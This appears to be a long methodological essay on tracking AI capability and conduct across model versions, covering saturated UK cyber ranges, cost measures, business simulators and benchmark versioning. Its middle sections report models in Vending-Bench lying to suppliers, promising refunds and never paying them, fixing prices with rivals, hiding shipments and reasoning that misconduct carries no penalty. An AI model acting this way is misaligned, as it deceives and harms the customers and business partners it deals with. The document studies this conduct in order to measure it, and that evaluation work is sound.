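A test gradually becomes less informative as models approach a perfect success rate. Suppose the chance *p* that a model completes a task rises with its ability along an S-shaped logistic curve. The information one run gives about that ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.05 at 95 per cent and 0.01 at 99 per cent. A tester therefore needs about 25 times as many runs at 99 per cent as at 50 per cent to measure a model's ability with the same precision.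 In the spring of 2026, with completion rates of 30 to 60 per cent, The Last Ones was about as informative as a pass-or-fail test can be.

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 tests of language models and put 29 of them in the two highest classes. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, and tests with more questions were less so. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 tests were private. The group suspects that developers gradually optimise for tests they can see, which would explain the effect of age. However, AISI's next range saturated while it was still new.

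### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April 2026, when it reported the first completions of The Last Ones, that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the best models. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no route planted by the designers for a model to find.

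The range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
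|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
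| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's count excludes one run that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the range had no human defenders.

A setup error complicates the result. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login credentials. The models therefore started as if someone had already broken into the network. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol probably still holds, because the fault was in the range's own network and the older model presumably had the same advantage. The Last Ones also starts from inside the network. But the result doesn't show that these models would have got in from outside. AISI plans to correct the fault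 and test both starting positions, and scores from the corrected version won't be comparable with these.

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on 12 runs is also consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 22 per cent. A model that fails with probability *f* has a (1 − *f*)¹² chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 22 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 runs, the limit is 24 per cent. The two models' results could look the same even if one never failed and the other failed one time in five. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, AISI would need 299 successes in a row, which would cost about $50,000 at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run.

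Zero Energy took five months of work, but the two Astra models saturated it on first use. The success rate rose from zero to 100% somewhere between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and completion rates alone can't show how far the Astra models exceed the required level. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, since nobody had used the range before and the models had no internet access. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid test is good news in the sense that models have mastered the task.

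### Cost as a second measure

The same problem arose with Atari games in 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a reference human score on all 57 games in the standard set. Many of the games have no maximum score, so the set was not strictly saturated, but the comparison with humans that most people cared about could no longer show much progress. Some researchers turned to comparing how well programs could play after only about two hours of practice.

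The equivalent for language models is the time and money needed for each success. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to complete Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Both models completed the range at the same rate, but the newer one needed well under half the time and money.

Costs, like scores, vary between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), about a third of the model's median cost. With only a dozen runs of each model, a reader would want every run's cost before treating the ratio of 2.6 as exact.

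Cost can also help where scores are noisy but far from any ceiling. GPT-6 Sol's vending balance was $1,087 below GPT-6 Astra's. If the ± figures are standard deviations and GPT-6 Sol varies as much as Astra, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, too little to rank them confidently. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, a difference that would be more useful than the gap in balances to someone running a shop.

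Dollar cost is an unreliable measure of progress because the developer sets the price. If OpenAI halved its fees, the same runs would cost less even though no model had improved. The open-weight comparison shows how loosely price can track ability. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far than either. Tokens and hours are steadier measures, though hours depend on the host's hardware and the computing per token varies between models. Recording all three will at least let readers tell a price cut from a more efficient attack.

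AISI's token cap on its narrow suite also rewards efficiency and keeps most scores below the ceiling. Even so, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. The longest task takes a human 12 hours, so results on the suite can't establish how the model would do on a 30-hour task.

### Harder tiers and newer simulators

A series of increasingly difficult simulators can stay useful for longer than any single one if the capability levels they measure overlap. For each pair of neighbouring models, there should be at least one simulator on which both score above 0 and below 100 per cent. Otherwise the tester learns only which model is better, not by how much. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint scored 6 of 10 on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, which linked those two simulators well. None of the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models linked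 Zero Energy to either of them in this way.

The security company Irregular has a ladder of this kind, although its tasks use real software and hardware. On its FrontierCyber suite, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had intermediate scores on three of the four levels, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
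| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On Zero Energy, one of these two models scored zero and the other got full marks. The graded levels show a more gradual difference between them, and the Elite level leaves room for later models to improve. However, the levels are not in order of difficulty for the models. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy than on either of those. Designers tend to grade tasks by how hard people find them, so a tester who wants to use the levels as a scale should first check that the order also holds for models.

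Designers can also choose a score without a fixed maximum, such as the bank balance in Vending-Bench 2. The balance is still limited in practice, because the machine holds a limited amount of stock and customers buy a limited amount each day. At some point the best models will approach what a perfect trader could earn, and their scores will cluster. Testers will then have no stated maximum, such as 32, to show them that the simulator is saturating.

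In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a newer simulator, an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the cash at the end. The agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It has to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients while competitors and the economy keep changing. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. *CEO-BENCH* also includes a program that runs the company by fixed rules without a language model. Because that program never changes, it gives later readers the same reference point whichever models are current.

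Every model the group tested finished below it. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended above their starting $1 million, and they did so in their best runs. Even the strongest models did not make a profit consistently. Each model had three runs, and the best of three typically lies about 0.85 standard deviations above a model's true average, so these results overstate every model's average performance, especially for models whose results vary most.

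CEO-Bench leaves plenty of room to measure improvement among the strongest models, but it separates weaker ones less well. Most of the models often went bankrupt before the 500 days were over, and bankrupt companies have about the same final cash whether they lasted 100 days or 400. A simulator that is too hard for most models separates them as badly as one that is too easy. The day of bankruptcy would distinguish these models better than final cash does.

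A new simulator also starts a new series, and the old ranking may not carry over. Claude Opus 4.7 made more money than Opus 4.8 from the vending machine, but in CEO-Bench's simulated software company, Opus 4.8 had a run that ended above its starting cash and Opus 4.7 did not. CEO-Bench results therefore can't extend the vending-machine series, even after converting the dollars. Final cash also doesn't show how each model ran its company. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early, became passive once it had cash in reserve, and lost every customer partway through the simulation, while Fable 5 kept a smaller base and kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run.

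## Comparing decisions and conduct across versions

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test whether a model can run a business sensibly over a long period, not to catch misconduct. Petersson, a co-founder of the company, said in a 2026 talk that the team's attention shifted when it ran Claude Opus 4.6, which began to do things he considered wrong and in some cases illegal. Nobody had told the model to cheat, but the simulator has suppliers who bargain and customers who complain, and lying to either can save money. Each run's trajectory therefore shows how the model earned its bank balance.

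### From Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Sol

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an article on a site for Claude users, summarises what Andon Labs found in February 2026. When a customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 promised her $3.50 but never sent it, reasoning that every dollar counted. It later listed refund avoidance in its review of the year as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also told a supplier that it was an exclusive customer buying more than 500 units a month, although it had been ordering from the supplier's competitors, and got a 40 per cent price cut.

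The same model also played in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the simulator in which several models run machines at the same location. It got all three rivals to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reported that it also steered rivals to expensive suppliers and, months later, denied having done so.

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved in much the same way, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was far more honest. When it told a supplier what others were charging, the prices were real. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, and Opus 4.7 paid none while GPT-5.5 paid them all.

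The Claude models' conduct improved with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, but the improvement did not last. Andon Labs found no deception in Opus 4.8's runs, only price-fixing, and less of that than before. In one game the model considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the rules allowed it, and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 per cent. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, tested in June, invented a cheaper competing distributor to bargain with a supplier. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

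Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, against two for the GPT model and one for the Kimi model, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs reported in September that Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

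| Model | Lies to suppliers | Price-fixing | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Organised a cartel with all three rivals | Promised but not paid |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Paid none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Yes, but less often | No false promises found |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | In all six arena games | Paid $8.54 across six arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | None | Refused |

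Lying and price-fixing did not rise and fall together. Opus 4.8 stopped lying but kept fixing prices, and Opus 5.5 did the reverse. A single conduct score that averaged the two might have rated these models about the same, even though a regulator and a supplier would have different complaints about them.

OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than any other model. GPT-6 Sol, which came second, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to pull. Grok 4.7, tested at the same time, wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

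Misconduct was not necessary for a high score, and some of it earned very little. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 across six arena games and still won, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 in the same games. The difference is about $108 a game, which is small for a business that typically ends the year with thousands of dollars.

### What counts as a lie

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it can read at a given moment) when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Models often misremember prices, so counting every false price as a lie would mostly measure memory.

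On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier a false list of the prices its previous distributor had charged. Every price on the list was between 78 and 80 per cent of what the model had paid, and its reasoning shows it calculating the figures. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price.

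While haggling, Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 whether it could match $2.45. Two steps later it told a different supplier that its other wholesaler already charged $2.45. A buyer may ask for any price, but the later message misstated a price that the model had just seen.

The rule is strict, so it probably undercounts lies. It can also favour a model whose history is compacted more often. The scaffold compacts older text when a run outgrows the context window, and exact prices may be lost. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and compacted its history more than twice as often. A false quote from Opus 4.8 would therefore be more likely to pass as an honest mistake. If Andon Labs applied the same rule in May, this could account for part of that model's clean record, though deliberate inventions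 would still have shown up in its reasoning.

A tester can check for this by comparing every quoted price with the full trajectory and publishing separate counts of false statements and lies. If lies fall from one version to the next while false statements stay level, the newer model may only have a worse memory.

### Situations and choices

Opus 4.6 took concerning actions "more often than prior models", according to an Andon Labs assessment quoted in Inc. magazine. This could happen because a model behaves worse in situations its predecessors also met, or because it gets into tempting situations more often. Both can happen at once in a simulator, because a model's own actions partly determine the situations it meets.

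Two runs almost never reach exactly the same world state, so a tester has to group world states into kinds of situation, such as "in a dispute with a supplier". Let *d*(*s*) be the share of its time that a model spends in situation *s*, and let *p*(*s*) be how often it lies when it is there. Its overall rate of lying is the sum over all situations:

rate = Σₛ *d*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)

Suppose that two versions of a model lie only during disputes, with these invented figures:

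| | Time in disputes | Lies when in a dispute | Lies overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| New model | 40% | 20% | 8% |

The overall rate has risen from 5 to 8 per cent, even though the new model lies less than half as often in a dispute as the old one. A fair comparison gives both models the same mix of situations. If each spent 10 per cent of its time in disputes, the old model would lie 5 per cent of the time and the new one 2 per cent. At 40 per cent, the figures would be 20 and 8 per cent. Demographers make the same adjustment when they compare death rates between countries with many old people and countries with few.

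The change can also be split into two parts. The extra time spent in disputes raised lying by 10.5 percentage points, which is the increase in that time multiplied by the average of the two lying rates (0.30 × 0.35). The fall in the lying rate reduced lying by 7.5 points, which is the size of that fall multiplied by the average time in disputes (0.30 × 0.25). The net result is the rise of 3 points.

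The total number of lies is the right figure for suppliers, who receive more lies than before. A developer who wants to know whether training made the model more honest should look at the rate within disputes, and should also ask why the new model has four times as many of them. Adjusting for the number of disputes is fair if the simulator happened to send the model more dishonest suppliers. But if the model caused the disputes by paying late or breaking agreements, adjusting would leave that bad conduct out of the comparison.

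In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, and the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's. Over equal numbers of runs, Fable 5 therefore sent at least twelve times as many coordinating emails.

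This adjustment may still be too generous to Fable 5. A model decides whether to email a rival, and one trying to form a cartel has a reason to write more. Refund requests allow a cleaner comparison because customers start them. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds, so a difference in opportunity cannot explain why one paid none and the other paid all.

The grouping can also hide differences. If the new model's disputes are mostly about $5 and the old model's were about $500, the group "in a dispute" combines cases with different temptations. Narrower groups fix this but contain fewer cases, and if the groups are narrow enough, the tester may be comparing only two disputes with three.

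### Restarting from saved world states

The direct solution is to put both models in the same situation. A tester pauses a run at a chosen moment, such as just after a supplier has sent a disputed invoice, and saves the world state along with the agent's notes and message history. Each model then continues from that point many times, and the tester counts how often it lies. The Atari emulator could already save and restore a game this way, but a tester of agents also has to save the agent's notes and messages, because they affect what the agent does next.

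Petersson describes an experiment of this kind. Andon Labs also runs real radio stations with AI models as hosts, and a station run by Google's Gemini once played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. To measure how often models would do this, the company cloned the station, including the agent's accumulated history, and replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90 per cent of its trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in a little over half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none.

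With 25 trials each, the difference between Grok and Opus is clear. Each of the two observed rates of zero is consistent with a true rate as high as 11 per cent, by the same calculation as for Zero Energy. In some trials, Gemini mentioned the song's history and the need for care in its reasoning but played it anyway, so a tester who scored only the reasoning would have got those trials wrong.

Restarts would also settle the invented example with little computation. If the old model lies in half of its disputes and the new one in a fifth, 25 restarts of each would give a gap of about 2.3 standard errors. Each restart might need only a few new messages, compared with thousands for a simulated year. It would be best to take 25 disputes from different runs and restart each model once in each, because variety helps here as it does with seeds.

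Some misconduct takes longer to appear. Opus 4.6 promised Bonnie a refund in a reply that looked good when it was sent, but never paid her. A restart that stopped after the reply would have recorded only the promise, so the continuation has to run until the refund is due.

A restarted model also inherits actions that it didn't choose. In the bakery, a new model might take over from one that had lied to the flour supplier three times. It would find those lies among its own sent emails, and might keep lying to stay consistent or because the earlier messages set an example. Testers can check for this by restarting each model from histories written by several others. If the new model lies only when it inherits a history that contains lies, its lying is partly due to that history.

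More fundamentally, restarts put models into situations they would never have got into themselves. Suppose a careful model pays its invoices on time and so has almost no disputes. If a tester drops it into a hundred disputes saved from a careless model's runs, it may handle them badly, because its own way of working rarely leads to them. The restarts would make it look worse than it is in practice, because they don't measure its skill at avoiding disputes. Conversely, states saved only from an old model's runs leave out situations that the new model is the first to reach, such as a supply chain that its rivals all depend on. A series should therefore save states from every model's runs and keep publishing the totals from complete runs beside the restart results.

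### Inability and restraint

A model that never runs a cartel may be honest, or it may be unable to run one. To fix prices with three rivals, a model has to write to them, agree on a price, remember it for months and notice when one of them undercuts it. An early model that lost track of its own stock could not have done this even if it had been willing. Weak bargaining also makes honesty harder to judge. According to Futurism, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, paying $2.40 for soda cans and $6 for energy drinks, and once paid a supplier that had gone out of business. A model that doesn't bargain has little use for invented price quotes, so the absence of lies from its emails would be poor evidence of honesty.

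Misconduct counts are hard to compare across any long series of model versions. As models improve, they become capable of more kinds of misconduct, so the count can rise even if their disposition to misbehave has not changed.

Opus 4.8 is the hardest case to interpret, because it behaved better than Opus 4.7 but performed worse. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But inability can't explain why Opus 4.8 didn't lie, because a false quote takes only one sentence. The model could manage a cartel, which is much harder, and it threatened rivals with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price.

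When Opus 4.8 turned down a shady deal, its written reasoning usually suggested that it was worried about punishment. In one case it rejected collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A count of cartels doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but a model that refuses for fear of a penalty may stop refusing once it learns that there is none. In one run, Opus 5 ignored refund emails, reasoning that there was no clear penalty for doing so. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, so a better test would be to vary the penalty and see whether the model's conduct changes.

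A change in training may explain why deception and earnings fell together. Petersson says that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.8 mentions removing part of the training meant to teach business skills, and he attributes the model's poor results to this. The same change might also have removed a habit of ruthless bargaining, but nobody has tested this.

The best evidence of restraint is a model noticing an opportunity to misbehave and declining it. Opus 5.5 declined to collude about thirty times, and its reasoning shows that it had considered colluding. Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is indirect. It leads the table, so it can surely write a false quote, and its honesty is very unlikely to come from inability.

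If the trajectories contain no such refusals, a tester can run a separate check in which the instructions explicitly allow the act. A model that runs a competent cartel when told cartels are allowed, and never otherwise, is showing restraint. If it fails to run one even with permission, we can't infer anything about its honesty from the absence of cartels in its other runs.

### Why the arena is not a fixed simulator

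Nearly all the evidence on price-fixing comes from games with several agents, because a model alone in Vending-Bench 2 has no rivals to collude with. In the arena, the rule that produces the next world state has an extra input:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

Here *b*ₜ stands for the rivals' actions. Andon Labs scores each agent separately, but all of them sell at the same location and can undercut, trade with or write to one another. Changing the rivals therefore changes the simulator, even if the code is the same.

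The rivals have kept changing. Opus 4.6 played against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Opus 5's opponents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a Kimi model, and Opus 5.5 met GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. This matters for collusion because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so one rival that keeps its prices low can make a cartel agreement worthless to everyone else.

GPT-5.5's record shows how much a model's rivals can affect its conduct. When Andon Labs first tested it, only its participation in price cartels gave them some concern. In five later games against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, under the same model name, it never accepted an invitation to join a cartel. Opus 4.8 did accept invitations in those games, but Fable 5 proposed every cartel. If Fable 5 had been replaced by a rival that proposed none, Opus 4.8 might have finished all five games without colluding.

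Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 joined none in four. This difference is unlikely to be luck. If both models were equally prone to collude, the chance that all six cartel games would be Opus 5's is 1 in 210. But neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded either, so Opus 5.5 may have had no partners. Still, Opus 5.5 rejected the idea of colluding about thirty times, which suggests a real change in the model because it made those decisions itself. Different rivals might have made it a better offer, though.

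An arena could become a fixed simulator if the tester froze the rivals as well. Every new model would play against the same three checkpoints, or against three programs that follow written rules. Checkpoints are more realistic, but the tester loses them when their developer stops serving them. Rule-based rivals stay available, but a clever model may learn to exploit them. The tester can also save the moment when a rival's proposal arrives and restart each model from there, so that every model receives the same email whether or not a rival would have sent it in that model's own run.

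### The instruction to maximise profit

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the model to maximise profits and say it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance. Claude World quotes a stronger instruction, to "do whatever it takes". A serious objection is that the misconduct is therefore an artefact of the prompt. On this view, a model told that only money counts, in a world where the customers don't exist and nobody enforces the law, is playing the game it was given, and is no more dishonest than a poker player who bluffs. According to TechRepublic, agents in the arena can write to a management address, but every message gets the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", so the model can reasonably conclude that conduct is not part of the test.

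The objection is right about absolute rates. How often Opus 5 lies to suppliers under this instruction does not show how often it would lie for a shop whose owner cares about the shop's reputation. Some models do treat the simulated world as a game. Fable 5, for example, considered not paying a refund because the customer was only part of the simulation. Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour in other ways.

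The instruction to earn money is a much weaker explanation of differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had the same goal, but only GPT-5.5 paid its refunds. GPT-6 Astra, also told to earn money, earned the most and told no lies. Poker players have all agreed to a game that includes bluffing. The vending-machine prompt describes an ordinary business and does not ask for deception, so a model that lies to suppliers has added the lying itself.

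The prompt could still affect the comparison, because one model may read "solely" literally while another assumes, as most employees would, that the usual rules of business still apply. The difference in their conduct would then partly reflect how they interpret a harsh instruction. This is useful to know because real employers also write careless instructions, but it is a narrower finding than one model being more honest in general.

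A tester can separate these explanations by running every model under two prompts, the existing one and the same prompt with an added sentence requiring honesty and obedience to the law. The added sentence may have an effect, since TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI models that manage other AI models, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. If the sentence stopped Opus 5.5 from inventing price lists, a company using the model could largely solve the problem by writing a better prompt. If the lies continued, the profit instruction could no longer excuse them. Both prompts would have to stay word for word the same for every later model, because softer wording would make the next version look more honest than it is.

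## What happens when the simulator itself changes

A tester can keep a prompt identical for years, but the rest of a simulator seldom stays unchanged that long. Its makers find bugs, software it downloads stops working, and models discover tricks that defeat its purpose. Leaving these faults in makes every new score less reliable, but fixing them may mean that new scores can't be compared with old ones.

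### Why simulators need repairs

In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the correct state and gave the right total, $708. It failed because the scoring program searched its reply for "1628", so a better model would fail too. In the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and conflicts with the airline's policy, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton HAL's leaderboard for AI agents.

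A simulator can also break even if no one changes it. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test in which agents work at a computer's command line, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026. Nine depended on something on the internet that had changed since the test was built. Eight gave the agent too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match the scoring. The instructions for one task called for a query in one database language, but the scoring checked for another.

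Repairs like these can change a score as much as a new model does. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) cites an audit by the Chinese developer Z.ai, which found that repairs to the software environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 per cent. The gain also varies between models. When Terminal-Bench's makers retested agents on the repaired version, most scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 per cent.

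Two teams can repair the same fault and end up with tests of different difficulty. When an instruction didn't match its scoring, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to state what the scoring program checked, which gives the agent part of the solution. Terminal-Bench's makers more often changed the scoring to accept any correct solution, so the task stayed as hard as its author intended.

Some changes correct a test and others make it easier, so it helps to report them separately. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) does this for a simulated office first released two years earlier. One correction fixed an instruction that always displayed "more than", even when the answer key assumed "less than". Other changes include fuller descriptions of the agents' tools and a limit of 200 results for one kind of search, while other searches still stop at five. The paper measures how much the corrections alone changed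 the scores.

Most repairs probably raise scores, because people look for faults in the tasks that good models fail, and few investigate passes that should have been failures.

### Version numbers

*Inspect Evals* is a public collection of more than 200 tests for AISI's evaluation software. Each test has a version such as 3-A. Its *Task Versioning* rules require a new number whenever a change could make a model's new results not comparable with its old ones, such as a bug fix that affects results, a new prompt, or a change to the data or scoring. The letter changes when only the interface changes. If a programmer renames a setting from "max_toks" to "max_tokens", old commands stop working but scores stay the same, so 3-D becomes 3-E. The number and letter change independently, and neither ever returns to an earlier value.

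Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows why this matters with MLE-bench, in which agents enter machine-learning competitions. Version 4-B raised the time limit to six minutes per sample, which changed the number. It also added settings for processors and memory, which changed the letter. A tester who ran GPT-4o before the update and GPT-5 after it could mistake the effect of the longer limit for a better model. The guide gives these illustrative scores, as the percentage of competitions with a valid entry:

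| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.0 | 95.5 |

GPT-5 leads by 4.6 points in the comparison across versions, but by only 3.1 or 3.5 points within a single version. These gaps are all smaller than one standard error, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but can't show that GPT-5 is better.

Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* gives a second example, in which GPT-4o won a medal in 18.2 per cent of competitions on version 3-A and 31.8 per cent on version 4-B. The guide attributes the rise to version 4-B's longer time limit. That is plausible, but the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors if the two runs are independent, and the share of valid entries was the same on both versions.

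Reinforcement learning researchers had a similar convention earlier. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard library of environments in which any change to an environment's behaviour should raise its version number. For example, the library's taxi game moved to version 4 in April 2026 because rain in the game had not worked as documented, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

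### The same label on a different engine

A version number only reflects changes that somebody has noticed. The best-known failure of this kind affected simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, including Ant, a four-legged robot that learns to walk. At each step, Ant receives 111 numbers about its body, 84 of which describe the forces of contact with the ground. The GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* reported that all 84 were always zero when the task ran on MuJoCo 2.0. The task was still called Ant-v2, even though the robot no longer received any data about contact forces.

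*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warned other researchers that results obtained this way were not comparable with earlier work, and used MuJoCo 1.5 for its own experiments. In the discussion of the bug report, one researcher argued that two methods tested on the same engine could still be compared with each other. That is true, but another feared that the methods might rank differently on the older engine.

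The original robot tasks came out in 2016 and have had five numbered revisions since. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists the bugs that the latest revision fixes. In earlier versions, some robots received the reward for a healthy posture even when they had fallen over, a penalty for hard contact was always zero, and one robot's left foot had about twice the friction of its right.

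Whether results remain comparable across versions also depends on the robot. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation, training results on v2 and v3 are identical with default settings. Results on v4 are comparable with v2 and v3 results for most robots, but not for Ant or the humanoids. Half Cheetah, a two-dimensional runner, behaves identically in v4 and v5. Researchers can therefore continue some series of results across a version change but have to restart others.

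These problems also affect trends estimated from published papers. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) estimated that the practice programs needed to reach a fixed score on Half Cheetah halved about every nine months. But the early papers used version 1, later ones used version 2, and some didn't state their version. Version 2 used a new interface to the physics engine, so some of the apparent progress could come from the switch. Dorner marked the switch on the chart, which at least lets readers check whether the trend changes there.

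A version change can also make progress look like decline. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports lower scores than earlier work on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The earlier work used the first version of Meta-World, while the 2022 paper used the second, which has observations three times as large and entirely new reward functions.

Software can partly automate the search for unnoticed changes. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, work out equations that a simulator's physics must satisfy, such as the fixed length of a robot's limb, and check whether each release still satisfies them. Across 350 pairs of releases, they found no sign of changed physics, but they did find an out-of-date reading in one robot arm's observations. This suggests that the physics is fairly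 stable. The documented problems with Ant were in the rewards and observations that the surrounding software computes. A simulated shop has few such equations, but its makers could replay a fixed list of actions after every update and check that the resulting world state is the same.

### Freezing the old version

The simplest way to continue a series of results is to test every new model on the old version of the simulator. Inspect Evals explains how to find and install the code from before a given update, and the tester then runs only the new model.

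But a frozen simulator keeps its old faults. If the answer key for a refund is wrong, the strongest models will eventually pass everything except the faulty tasks, and the series will level off below 100 per cent. Frozen code can also stop working. Version 3-A of MLE-bench, for example, had to drop a competition that was no longer available. The Farama Foundation keeps old versions of the robot environments in a separate package, but no longer includes v1 or v0 in Gymnasium. It also notes that MuJoCo's behaviour shifts slightly between releases because the engine adds numbers in a different order, so repeating a run exactly requires the same MuJoCo release as well as the same seed.

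### Backfilling and rescoring

Backfilling means running the older models again on the new version. All the scores then share one version and benefit from the repairs.

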